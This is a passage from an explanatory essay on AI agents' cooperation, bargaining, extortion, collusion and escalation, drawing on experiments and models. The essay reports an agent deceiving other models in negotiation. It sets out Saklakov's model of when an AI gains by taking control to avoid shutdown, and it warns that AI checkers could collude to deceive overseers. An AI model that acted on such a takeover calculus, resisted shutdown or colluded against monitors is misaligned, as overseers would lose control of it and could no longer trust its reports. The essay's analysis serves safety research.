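When more is at stake, a delegate that misunderstands its principal could start a conflict that the principal would have wanted to avoid, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They consider intent-aligned AI systems, which try to do what their principals want. They call a conflict "unendorsed" if the principal, on reflection, wouldn't have approved of it when they deployed the AI. A conflict can therefore be unendorsed even if the principal supports it when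 it starts, perhaps because someone has manipulated them by then.

For an intent-aligned AI to enter such a conflict, it must either lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants in a dispute. Consulting the principal must also fail to prevent the conflict.

A principal's preferences in a dispute include how bad they think a particular conflict would be. The two countries that claimed a territory worth 100, where war would cost each side 10, could still make a deal if their estimates of one side's chance of winning differed by up to 20 percentage points. If each sends a delegate that thinks war would cost its principal only 1, the delegates can make a deal only if their estimates differ by no more than 2 points. A difference of 5 points would lead the delegates to war, though their principals could have settled.

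A principal may also have views about how to approach a hard bargaining problem, such as which ideas of fairness to consider or how much to think before making a commitment. These views are harder for a delegate to learn, because the principal may never have thought about them.

A capable delegate can avoid some of these mistakes by asking its principal first. An agent that wants to do what its principal wants has good reason to check before it does something irreversible, and one question about the cost of war would have corrected the mistake above. Clifton and his co-authors accept that an aligned AI should do this whenever possible. Asking helps most when the delegate knows it is unsure and has time to ask, and less when it is confidently wrong or has already made a commitment that seemed harmless but later led to a clash.

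Delegates may also have little time to consult their principals. Anthropic warns in its study of multiagent systems that current institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. If one side's delegate waits for its principal's answer while the other's acts at once, the slower side may lose its chance to commit first. Each principal then has a reason to let its delegate act without asking, even if both principals would prefer that neither delegate did.

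Asking the principal also helps only if the answer is independent of the delegate's view. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. These judgement calls often had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent may have done little harm, and a president might think harder about a war. But a delegate that misjudges a dispute may also give its principal a misleading description of it.

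Consultation has a drawback even when it works, because it brings back the principal's own mistakes. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, players gained less from an advisor they could overrule than from a delegate they couldn't. The researchers suggest that people let an agent act by itself but keep a short period in which to veto its decisions. A principal could reserve longer consultation for threats and permanent commitments, and let the agent trade chips without it.

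Even perfect consultation wouldn't prevent a war that a principal wants after careful reflection. Clifton and his co-authors treat such wars as a problem of the principals' motives, which better-aligned delegates can't solve.

They also consider the objection that people could leave all this research to aligned AI assistants, which would do it much faster. They agree that researchers should put off questions that can wait. But an AI might make a bad commitment before anyone has asked an assistant for help, so they propose preparing a manual for the people who will oversee such systems. It would explain how to train the systems to avoid failures of cooperation, and might include instructions to keep an AI from reasoning about some subjects at all, such as what distant superintelligences might do.

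## What does cooperation look like between unequal agents?

Some principals will have better delegates than others, and some agents may become far more capable than anyone they deal with. Unequal parties can still reach a deal that avoids a fight, but the weaker one may get very little from it.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger side would win a fight with probability 0.95. Fighting would cost it 2 and cost the weaker side 4, so a fight is worth 95 − 2 = 93 to the stronger side and 5 − 4 = 1 to the weaker one. Both would rather accept any deal that gives the weaker side between 1 and 7 than fight.

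If the sides were evenly matched and a fight cost each the same as before, these deals would give the side that is now weaker between 46 and 52. The imbalance therefore moves 45 from the weaker side to the stronger without narrowing the bargaining range. A deal that leaves the weaker side with 1 is as efficient as an even split, because in either case no other deal would be better for both sides.

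How much the weaker side gets also depends on who sets the terms. If the stronger side makes a single final offer, it can offer barely more than 1. If the two sides equally split the savings from not fighting, the weaker side gets 4. The table shows how the range changes with the circumstances.

| Case | Weaker side accepts at least | Stronger side gives at most |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 7 |
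| The weaker side's chance of winning doubles to 0.1 | 6 | 12 |
| Fighting costs the stronger side 20 | 1 | 25 |
| The stronger side would win for certain at no cost | 0 | 0 |

If a fight would do more damage to the stronger side, that side is willing to give up more to avoid it, but the least the weaker side would accept doesn't change. In the last row, a peaceful deal is still possible, but the weaker side hands over everything because fighting would leave it 4 worse off than that.

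### Mixing stronger and weaker players

In a repeated social dilemma, the stronger player can't simply take what it wants, because its earnings depend on the weaker player's cooperation. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by test score, high scorers learned to cooperate with one another and low scorers often didn't. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) examines what happens when high and low scorers play together. 214 people in Heidelberg played the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. About half played in groups sorted by score and the rest in mixed groups.

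Mixed groups cooperated more and earned more overall than groups sorted by score. Mixing helped low scorers more, and for longer, than it hurt high scorers. Over the first 20 games, players in high-scoring groups averaged about 2.5 points more than players in mixed groups, while those in low-scoring groups averaged about 5.6 points less. After that, the high-scoring groups' advantage was no longer significant, but the low-scoring groups were still behind.

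Low scorers seem to have learned from their partners. Players were more likely to start a game by cooperating if their earlier partners had done so, and low scorers in mixed groups met more partners who started that way.

However, high scorers were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected against them when they played in mixed groups. Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes, which they expect low scorers to make more often. A player who loses track of a plan may defect by accident, which makes cooperative plans less profitable for the partner.

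With these payoffs, cooperating until betrayed is better than always defecting if the chance that the partner has the same plan is above 16%. Suppose a partner with this plan has a 10% chance of defecting by mistake in each round, and both players defect for good after the first mistake. Cooperating until betrayed is then worth about 160 against that partner instead of 192, and the threshold rises to about 26%. If the chance of a mistake is 25%, the threshold rises to about 50%. The experimental data fit this explanation, since players used harsher strategies in groups that made more errors.

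People seem to forgive mistakes more readily when a partner isn't to blame. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found in 2012 that players became more forgiving when the experimenters introduced random errors, which punishing a partner can't prevent, into the players' choices.

### Knowing who scored higher

The players in the mixed groups didn't know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told each player in some pairs their own score and their partner's approximate score. This made them cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

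In the 2021 working paper by Lambrecht and colleagues, which had 100 players, disclosing scores cut the odds of opening a game with cooperation by about 70%. By the tenth game, players who saw scores opened with cooperation about 15 percentage points less often than those who didn't. The higher scorer in each pair accounted for the drop, while lower scorers didn't significantly change how they played. The higher scorers earned no more by defecting, and in later games they mostly went back to cooperating. The lower scorers earned less because they more often cooperated while the other player defected.

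Higher scorers might defect because they expect weaker partners to play badly and want to protect themselves, or because they hope to exploit partners who would keep cooperating. The published version favours the first explanation and describes the higher scorers as trusting their partners less.

Disclosure also affected play in Battle of the Sexes, where players want to match but prefer different matches. When a match gave one player 48 and the other 25, higher scorers pushed harder for their preferred match, and the pairs matched less often. When the payoffs were 48 and 12, higher scorers gave way more often, and the pairs matched about as often as before. The researchers suggest that the larger gap and the difference in scores together gave players an obvious way to settle who should get more. Knowing who is stronger can therefore work as a focal point, which in this case favoured the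 weaker player.

### Extortion

A sophisticated player may be able to exploit a partner without ending cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this in a long repeated game. Their payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One extortion strategy looks only at the previous round:

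| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These odds ensure that, over a long game, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the partner's. If s_X is the extortioner's average score and s_Y is the partner's, then

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

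whatever the partner does. The partner does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. Together they earn about 5.6 per round instead of the 6 they would get from full cooperation, so extortion wastes a little as well as dividing the gains unequally.

Press and Dyson prove that the partner gains no advantage by remembering more rounds than the extortioner, if the same game repeats indefinitely. But a partner who realises what is happening can refuse to cooperate. If it always defects, both get 1 per round, which is 0.91 less for the partner and 2.73 less for the extortioner. Refusing makes sense if it might persuade the extortioner to accept a fairer split, but if the extortioner will never change its strategy, the partner is worse off for refusing.

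Extortioners also do badly against each other, because both end up defecting and get 1 each. They could avoid this if they recognised one another and behaved differently. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage wouldn't last, because other strategies would evolve to counter the recognition.

People often refuse to go along with extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against computer programs without being told that their partners were programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as the theory predicts. But generous programs, which let their partners earn at least as much as they did, scored over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated 68%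 of the time with generous programs and 34% with extortionate ones, although both gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate.

People resist extortion less when they can't hope to change their partner. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether players knew they faced a computer. Extortion outscored generosity only when players knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds to learn, averaging 2.94 points per round against 2.26. Players may also feel less need to punish a machine for unfairness, so the result doesn't show that a stubborn human extortioner would do as well.

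Unequal power has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) reports an experiment in which one student played a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two partners. In some groups, this student could replace one of the partners every ten rounds with a third student, who earned nothing while waiting. Of the 29 students with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners earned 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, both sides earned 22.1 cents. A few partners resisted extortion, and most of them were soon replaced.

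More than half of the powerful students didn't extort anyone, so power made exploitation possible but not inevitable. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just ended cooperation.

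### Stronger and weaker AI negotiators

The newer language models that De Melo and colleagues tested were also wary of extortionate partners, but an agent trained for a particular game may find other weaknesses. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two players divide ten coins, which are worth more to whoever holds the better hand in rock-paper-scissors. An agent trained on this game learned to misstate which hand beat which and claim the coins for itself. In the paper's examples, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B accepted its false claims.

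Differences in general bargaining skill can also cost people money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of what the product had cost. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, the strong negotiator, with three weak ones, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it took in 9.5% less on average than a strong seller did, and GPT-3.5 took in 14% less. Weak buyers paid up to about 2% more.

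Those figures cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing made a deal. They leave out other losses, such as agreeing to a price the owner can't afford. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison went over budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Getting the best prices also didn't always bring the most profit. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller.

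These models are all old, and a more capable version of the weaker model would probably avoid many of the basic mistakes. The capability gap between the two models may matter more for prices. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen model and found that the larger ones got better deals, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found exploitative bargaining among frontier models and linked it to biases that have persisted as models have improved.

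Project Deal, the office market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, tested unequal agents with real goods. In two of its four versions, Anthropic randomly gave each employee an agent based on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus made about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. These price differences may be somewhat overestimated, because Opus might also have been better at finding promising trades.

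The employees hardly seemed to notice the difference between the models. On the seven-point fairness scale, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four versions without knowing which model they had in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. That split could easily arise by chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that some people could tell the difference. Still, someone who sells a bike for $38 has little reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65.

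*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. Everyone could have access to a basic agent service, or agents could carry credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would do little for a shopper who wants something from a large company, unless the company agreed to use a weaker agent. The paper also notes that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users. Someone with a mediocre agent might therefore do worse than a neighbour with a better one, but better than with no agent.

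### Would a much stronger agent trade at all?

Comparative advantage is the classic economic argument that the strong gain by trading with the weak. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 100 repairs in a day, while a person can write 1 report or make 4 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one report for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. If the AI trades 2 reports for 4 repairs, it ends up with 2 more reports than if it had made the repairs itself, and the person gets twice as many reports as they could have written in the same time.

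Both gain from trading compared with leaving each other alone, but the AI may also be able to take what the person has. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run a second machine, taking them would gain the AI another 100 reports a day, compared with 2 from trading. Even if they trade, the person may not earn a decent living, because 2 reports a day may not buy enough food. And if explaining and checking the repairs takes the AI more than 2 reports' worth of effort, it has no reason to trade.

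People who doubt that powerful AI would trade with us sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing away other insects. By Grace's rough estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and might clean a small cafeteria for $5. We can kill ants, but we can't force them to do this work. We don't hire them because they may not be able to remember an agreement and we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas AI systems could talk to us.

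Even a creature with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way, and accepting may leave the stronger side better off than removing it by force. In the opening example, the stronger side gives up something for the same reason, though never more than 7. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, but argues that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

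Communication may not be enough to bring about trade, though. Horses and dogs understand some instructions, but people get useful work from them by breeding them, training them and paying for their keep, not by bargaining with them. A much stronger agent might likewise need fewer resources to control people, or to build machines that replace them, than to bargain with them.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when taking control would pay. In the model, an AI earns r per period but has a probability p of being shut down in each period. It can end this risk by taking control once, at a cost C. It values income one period later at a fraction γ of income now. Taking control pays if

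γr/(1 − γ) − C > r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose r is 1 and γ is 0.99. With a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 and control is worth 99 minus its cost, so the AI takes control if the cost is less than about 49. If the risk falls to 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 91, and the AI takes control only if the cost is below 8. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 1% risk, wouldn't take control even at zero cost. Saklakov also proves that if the AI would be no worse off taking control, peace isn't stable, because people who foresee the danger will try to shut the AI down first.

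The model assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds and that people add nothing to the AI's income. Trade with people would add to that income. If it adds 9% and the risk of shutdown is 0.1%, the AI does better by cooperating, even if it would lose nothing by taking control. If the risk is 1%, trade would have to nearly double the AI's income.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to make such trade possible. They argue that, by default, people and AI systems with different goals face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gains by attacking. An AI has little reason to work for pay if its owner can take the pay back. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Many small trades would then give both sides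 something to lose from a conflict.

This could work while AI systems need things that people make and courts can enforce the contracts. But an AI that is gaining power might later do better by breaking its contracts, like the rising country that couldn't bind itself to a treaty. Suppose the AI learns to do some of the work itself, so that trade adds only 5% to its income instead of 9%. With a 0.1% risk of shutdown, it would then gain by taking control if that cost less than about three and a half periods' income.

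## Where do catastrophic risks from interacting AI systems fall?

A catastrophe could come from one AI system seizing control, but it could also come from several interacting systems, none of which was trying to take over. Hammond and colleagues point out that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and they expect such agents to help run power grids and transport networks. They divide the ways these groups can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and greater capability affects each differently.

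### Where capability helps and where it hurts

Miscoordination happens when agents fail to cooperate even though they want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The first learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and the second to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Cars that could talk to each other would have little trouble agreeing on a side. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect the problem to fade as AI improves, except where agents have to decide in a split second or can't communicate freely.

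Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any failure between agents whose goals partly clash, from overfishing to war. Capable AI could find settlements that people would miss, and could monitor whether the parties keep to them. But owners may use it to get ahead of their rivals, and agents that can settle our disputes may have more complicated ones of their own. Hammond and colleagues compare such agents to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

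In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. The two competing firms described earlier made 16 each, but they could make 18 each by agreeing to produce less. That would raise the price from 4 to 6 above cost. Together, the firms would gain 4, and their customers would lose 14.

Each firm would be tempted to break the agreement, because it could make 20.25 by producing more while the other held back. Once the other firm noticed and went back to competing, the firm that cheated would make only 16. Cheating therefore gains a firm 2.25 per period until its rival notices and costs it 2 per period afterwards. If the rival takes a year to notice, cheating may be worth it, but if software detects it within minutes, the firm gains almost nothing. Fast, reliable monitoring helps two sellers keep prices high in the same way it would help two countries keep a treaty.

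In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software to set prices. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found this raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Developers don't have to intend this result, because the software may learn that high prices are profitable.

Collusion could be far more dangerous if the outsiders it hurts are the people trying to control AI. Some safety plans have one AI system check another's work or argue against it. These plans could fail if the two systems worked together to deceive people. A more capable checker would catch more mistakes, but it would also be better at helping the other system deceive people.

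### Is the list of causes complete?

Clifton argues that harmful conflict between rational agents has only a few possible causes. An agent is rational here if it always chooses what it expects will best serve its goals.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden information | A can't tell whether B is tough |
| Promises that nobody can enforce | A rising country can't bind itself to a treaty |
| A prize that the agents can neither divide nor draw lots for | Two countries claim one holy site |
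| A bad equilibrium | Both hunters go after hare because each expects the other to |
| Wrong guesses about the other's choice | Both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | An agent refuses every deal because it thinks that offering one would be worse |

Clifton considers the last cause implausible and the bad equilibrium unlikely, but includes both for completeness.

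Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that if agents with no secrets can make conditional promises and draw lots together, they have an equilibrium for any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if every equilibrium among such agents is inefficient, they must lack at least one of these abilities. Agents with secrets may also fail because they can't or won't reveal them. Even when a good equilibrium exists, agents may settle on a worse one. They may also reach no equilibrium, because rational agents can still predict each other wrongly.

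One case seems to be missing. Suppose A and B share every fact they have, can sign binding treaties and can draw lots, but started out with different beliefs about how wars usually go. Like those of the two overconfident countries described earlier, their estimates may be so far apart that no deal satisfies both, so they fight. Afterwards, both wish they had reached the same result without fighting, even though neither hid anything or doubted the other's word.

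Clifton allows for "a few implausible edge cases", but this one may not be so implausible for AI systems with different training. The list assumes rational agents, so it excludes plain mistakes, and it treats each side as a single decision-maker. Clifton puts spite in a separate category because a purely spiteful agent may not prefer any available deal to fighting. Collusion doesn't belong on the list because the agents involved get what they want. The list also doesn't show how common each cause is, which matters more for judging the risk.

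### The order in which abilities arrive

Even if very capable AI systems could avoid all of these conflicts, AI systems might become dangerous before they can inspect one another or build successors that others can trust. Clifton is concerned about a period in which several AI systems improve gradually and none is far ahead. In that period, the systems might not foresee disputes that their own commitments could cause, and they might handle secrets and promises little better than people do.

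Suppose this period lasts three years and the risk of a catastrophic conflict is 5% a year. The total risk is then about 14%. If researchers developed ways to verify and commit in half the time, the total risk would fall to about 7%. Doubling the speed of all AI progress would also halve the period, but the yearly risk might rise, since rapid shifts in power can cause war.

Competition could prolong the period, because developers that stop to make their systems easier to inspect may fall behind. Partial progress could also do harm. Clifton points out that agents whose commitments become somewhat more believable may make more threats and would sometimes have to carry them out.

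The order isn't fixed, though. People could work on verification first, and software is easier to copy and test than an army. Clifton's argument gives a reason to expect a dangerous period but no estimate of how long it would last or how likely a disaster would be.

### Testing models on disasters

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on high-stakes scenarios. They started with a public catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks, had GPT-5.1 turn those involving several parties into scenarios based on simple games, and kept 1,535 of the scenarios. In one, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the defence ministers of two rival countries each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

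In the main test, each model played against itself. In 39% of cases, the players missed the outcome with the highest total payoff. The table shows how often they reached it in five of the games.

| Game | Average of all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 36% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 47% | 68% | 23% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | 85% | 20% |
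| Matching the other's choice | 80% | 92% | 50% |

Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between capability and these results. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, but GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

The 39% counts every missed opportunity equally, however serious, and isn't an estimate of how often AI would cause a catastrophe. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, a model that defects may also be acting as a loyal delegate would, since the minister's own country gains by speeding up.

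The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the games. Stating the payoffs as numbers lowered the share of best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers reduced the Prisoner's Dilemmas to payoffs with no story, the models defected about 91% of the time. A model that cooperates in a story about weapons might therefore behave differently when it sees the same decision as a table of numbers.

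The researchers then changed the rules for six of the models by adding text to their prompts. A mediator that privately recommended a move to each player raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%. Contracts raised it by only 3 points, and in Chicken they raised crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that were told the other side would swerve often went straight. Messages between the players raised crashes to 26%.

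The mediator in *CoopEval* could make moves for the players, but this one could only give advice. A self-interested player in a Prisoner's Dilemma still gains by ignoring advice to cooperate, so the improvement there must have come largely from the models' willingness to follow the advice. Agents trained to make as much money as possible for their owners might be less willing to do so.

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival countries. Tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of them. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never chose any.

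The models often predicted each other well, but this didn't prevent nuclear escalation. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time, partly because its opponents had come to expect restraint. It also ended up in an all-out nuclear war twice without choosing one, because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. The other side couldn't tell that these moves were unintended. Gemini chose all-out war once.

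Yet GPT-5.2 reached the best total outcome in 91% of Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios. The same model can look cautious in one test and reckless in another, so neither result reliably predicts what it would do in a real crisis.

The goals people give the models may explain some of the difference. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players found ways to avoid war in the first two versions. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list as Payne's did, and the researchers don't know which difference mattered.

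Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that the models fail to de-escalate because of their training texts, since strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. They also argue that such games reveal how language models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that the results matter because models already advise human strategists.

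The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues more generally that simple games with current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Current models may have seen the games in training, may recognise a test, and often don't pursue goals consistently enough to be meaningfully described as cooperating. Cobben and colleagues found signs that models were changing their behaviour because they suspected a test in under 1% of the written reasoning they sampled. Tests like these can show that a model is able to make a dangerous choice, which casts doubt on the idea that capable models always cooperate, but they can't show how often a real system would make such a choice with people checking its advice.

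### The race to build advanced AI

Within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) point out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time, but they list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

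How hard this problem is to solve depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning the prize and the risk of disaster is 10%. If either races, the risk is higher. A developer that races against a slow rival wins the prize 80% of the time if there is no disaster. These are the average payoffs for two levels of risk:

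| | Racing brings a 30% risk | Racing brings a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 45 each | 45 each |
| Both race | 35 each | 25 each |
| Only one races | 56 for the racer, 14 for the other | 40 for the racer, 10 for the other |

With a 30% risk, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. With a 50% risk, it is like a Stag Hunt, because each developer would go slowly if it were confident enough that the other would too. The game changes at about 44%.

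Part of the race could therefore be a mistake. If the true risk is 50% and both developers believe it is 30%, they will race even though a much safer equilibrium was available. Better forecasting would help. But someone who puts the risk of racing at 10% or less would see no cooperation problem, because both developers do at least as well by racing as by going slowly. There is no record of past cases to settle this disagreement. The companies' statements suggest that their leaders already take the danger seriously, so ignorance of the risk probably doesn't fully explain the race.

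Verification matters most in the 50% case. A developer should go slowly only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. The rival's promise wouldn't give it that confidence, because even a rival that planned to race would want the developer to go slowly. Outside evaluators might provide it if they could see what each company was training. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match a commitment on evaluators by Anthropic, which Amodei runs.

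In the 30% case, each developer would race even if it could see that its rival was going slowly. Stopping it would take a penalty of more than 21, since racing gains it 21 against a racing rival and 11 against a slow one. Companies normally set such penalties by contract, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei asked for a waiver from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. A lawsuit accuses the companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

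The same agreement can therefore look like cooperation to someone worried about a disaster and like collusion to a customer who wants a better product. A government could avoid some of this difficulty by setting the same limit for every company itself. The United States already has courts and regulators that could enforce such a limit, so domestically it mainly lacks a political decision to use them.

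No such authority has power over the United States and China. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi Jinping urging AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders still agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. In November, just after the United States tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

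A channel could correct misunderstandings about what each side wants, but neither side could use it to verify what the other is building or to punish a broken promise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An inspector might be able to count missiles but could hardly tell from a strike whether an officer had considered the AI's advice before approving it.

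### Could capable systems do this work themselves?

Some problems may need little dedicated research. The best models of late 2026 can already write programs that work well with strangers, and companies have a commercial reason to build agents that find profitable deals. Much of what researchers learn from today's models may be out of date within a year. Research on cooperation could also make threats more believable or collusion easier.

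One argument for dedicated research is that dangerous systems may arrive before trustworthy ones, which would then come too late to prevent the earlier conflicts. Companies also have a weaker incentive to develop shared ways to verify AI systems than to develop agents that bargain well for their customers. They can charge customers for the agents, but shared verification would benefit their rivals as much as themselves. People also can't count on colluding systems to help expose their own collusion.

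Clifton thinks researchers could try to keep early systems from making disastrous permanent commitments, rather than having to solve every hard bargaining problem in advance. People and more capable AI would then still have a chance to work out the rest. Hammond and colleagues want developers to test AI systems together, because most tests examine one system at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests studying separate traits, such as whether an agent keeps a promise that has become costly or likes to see others lose, which researchers could then track as models become more capable. But a list of traits may leave out something important, and the same trait can be good or bad depending on the others. For example, always keeping its word makes an agent a safer partner when it makes promises, but it also makes the agent more dangerous if it makes threats.

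Much of the disagreement is about which work can wait. People could probably wait for later AI systems to compare rules for dividing a prize. They have less reason to delay removing training that rewards an agent for hurting its rivals, because an agent that had learned to value its rivals' losses might not help undo what it learned.
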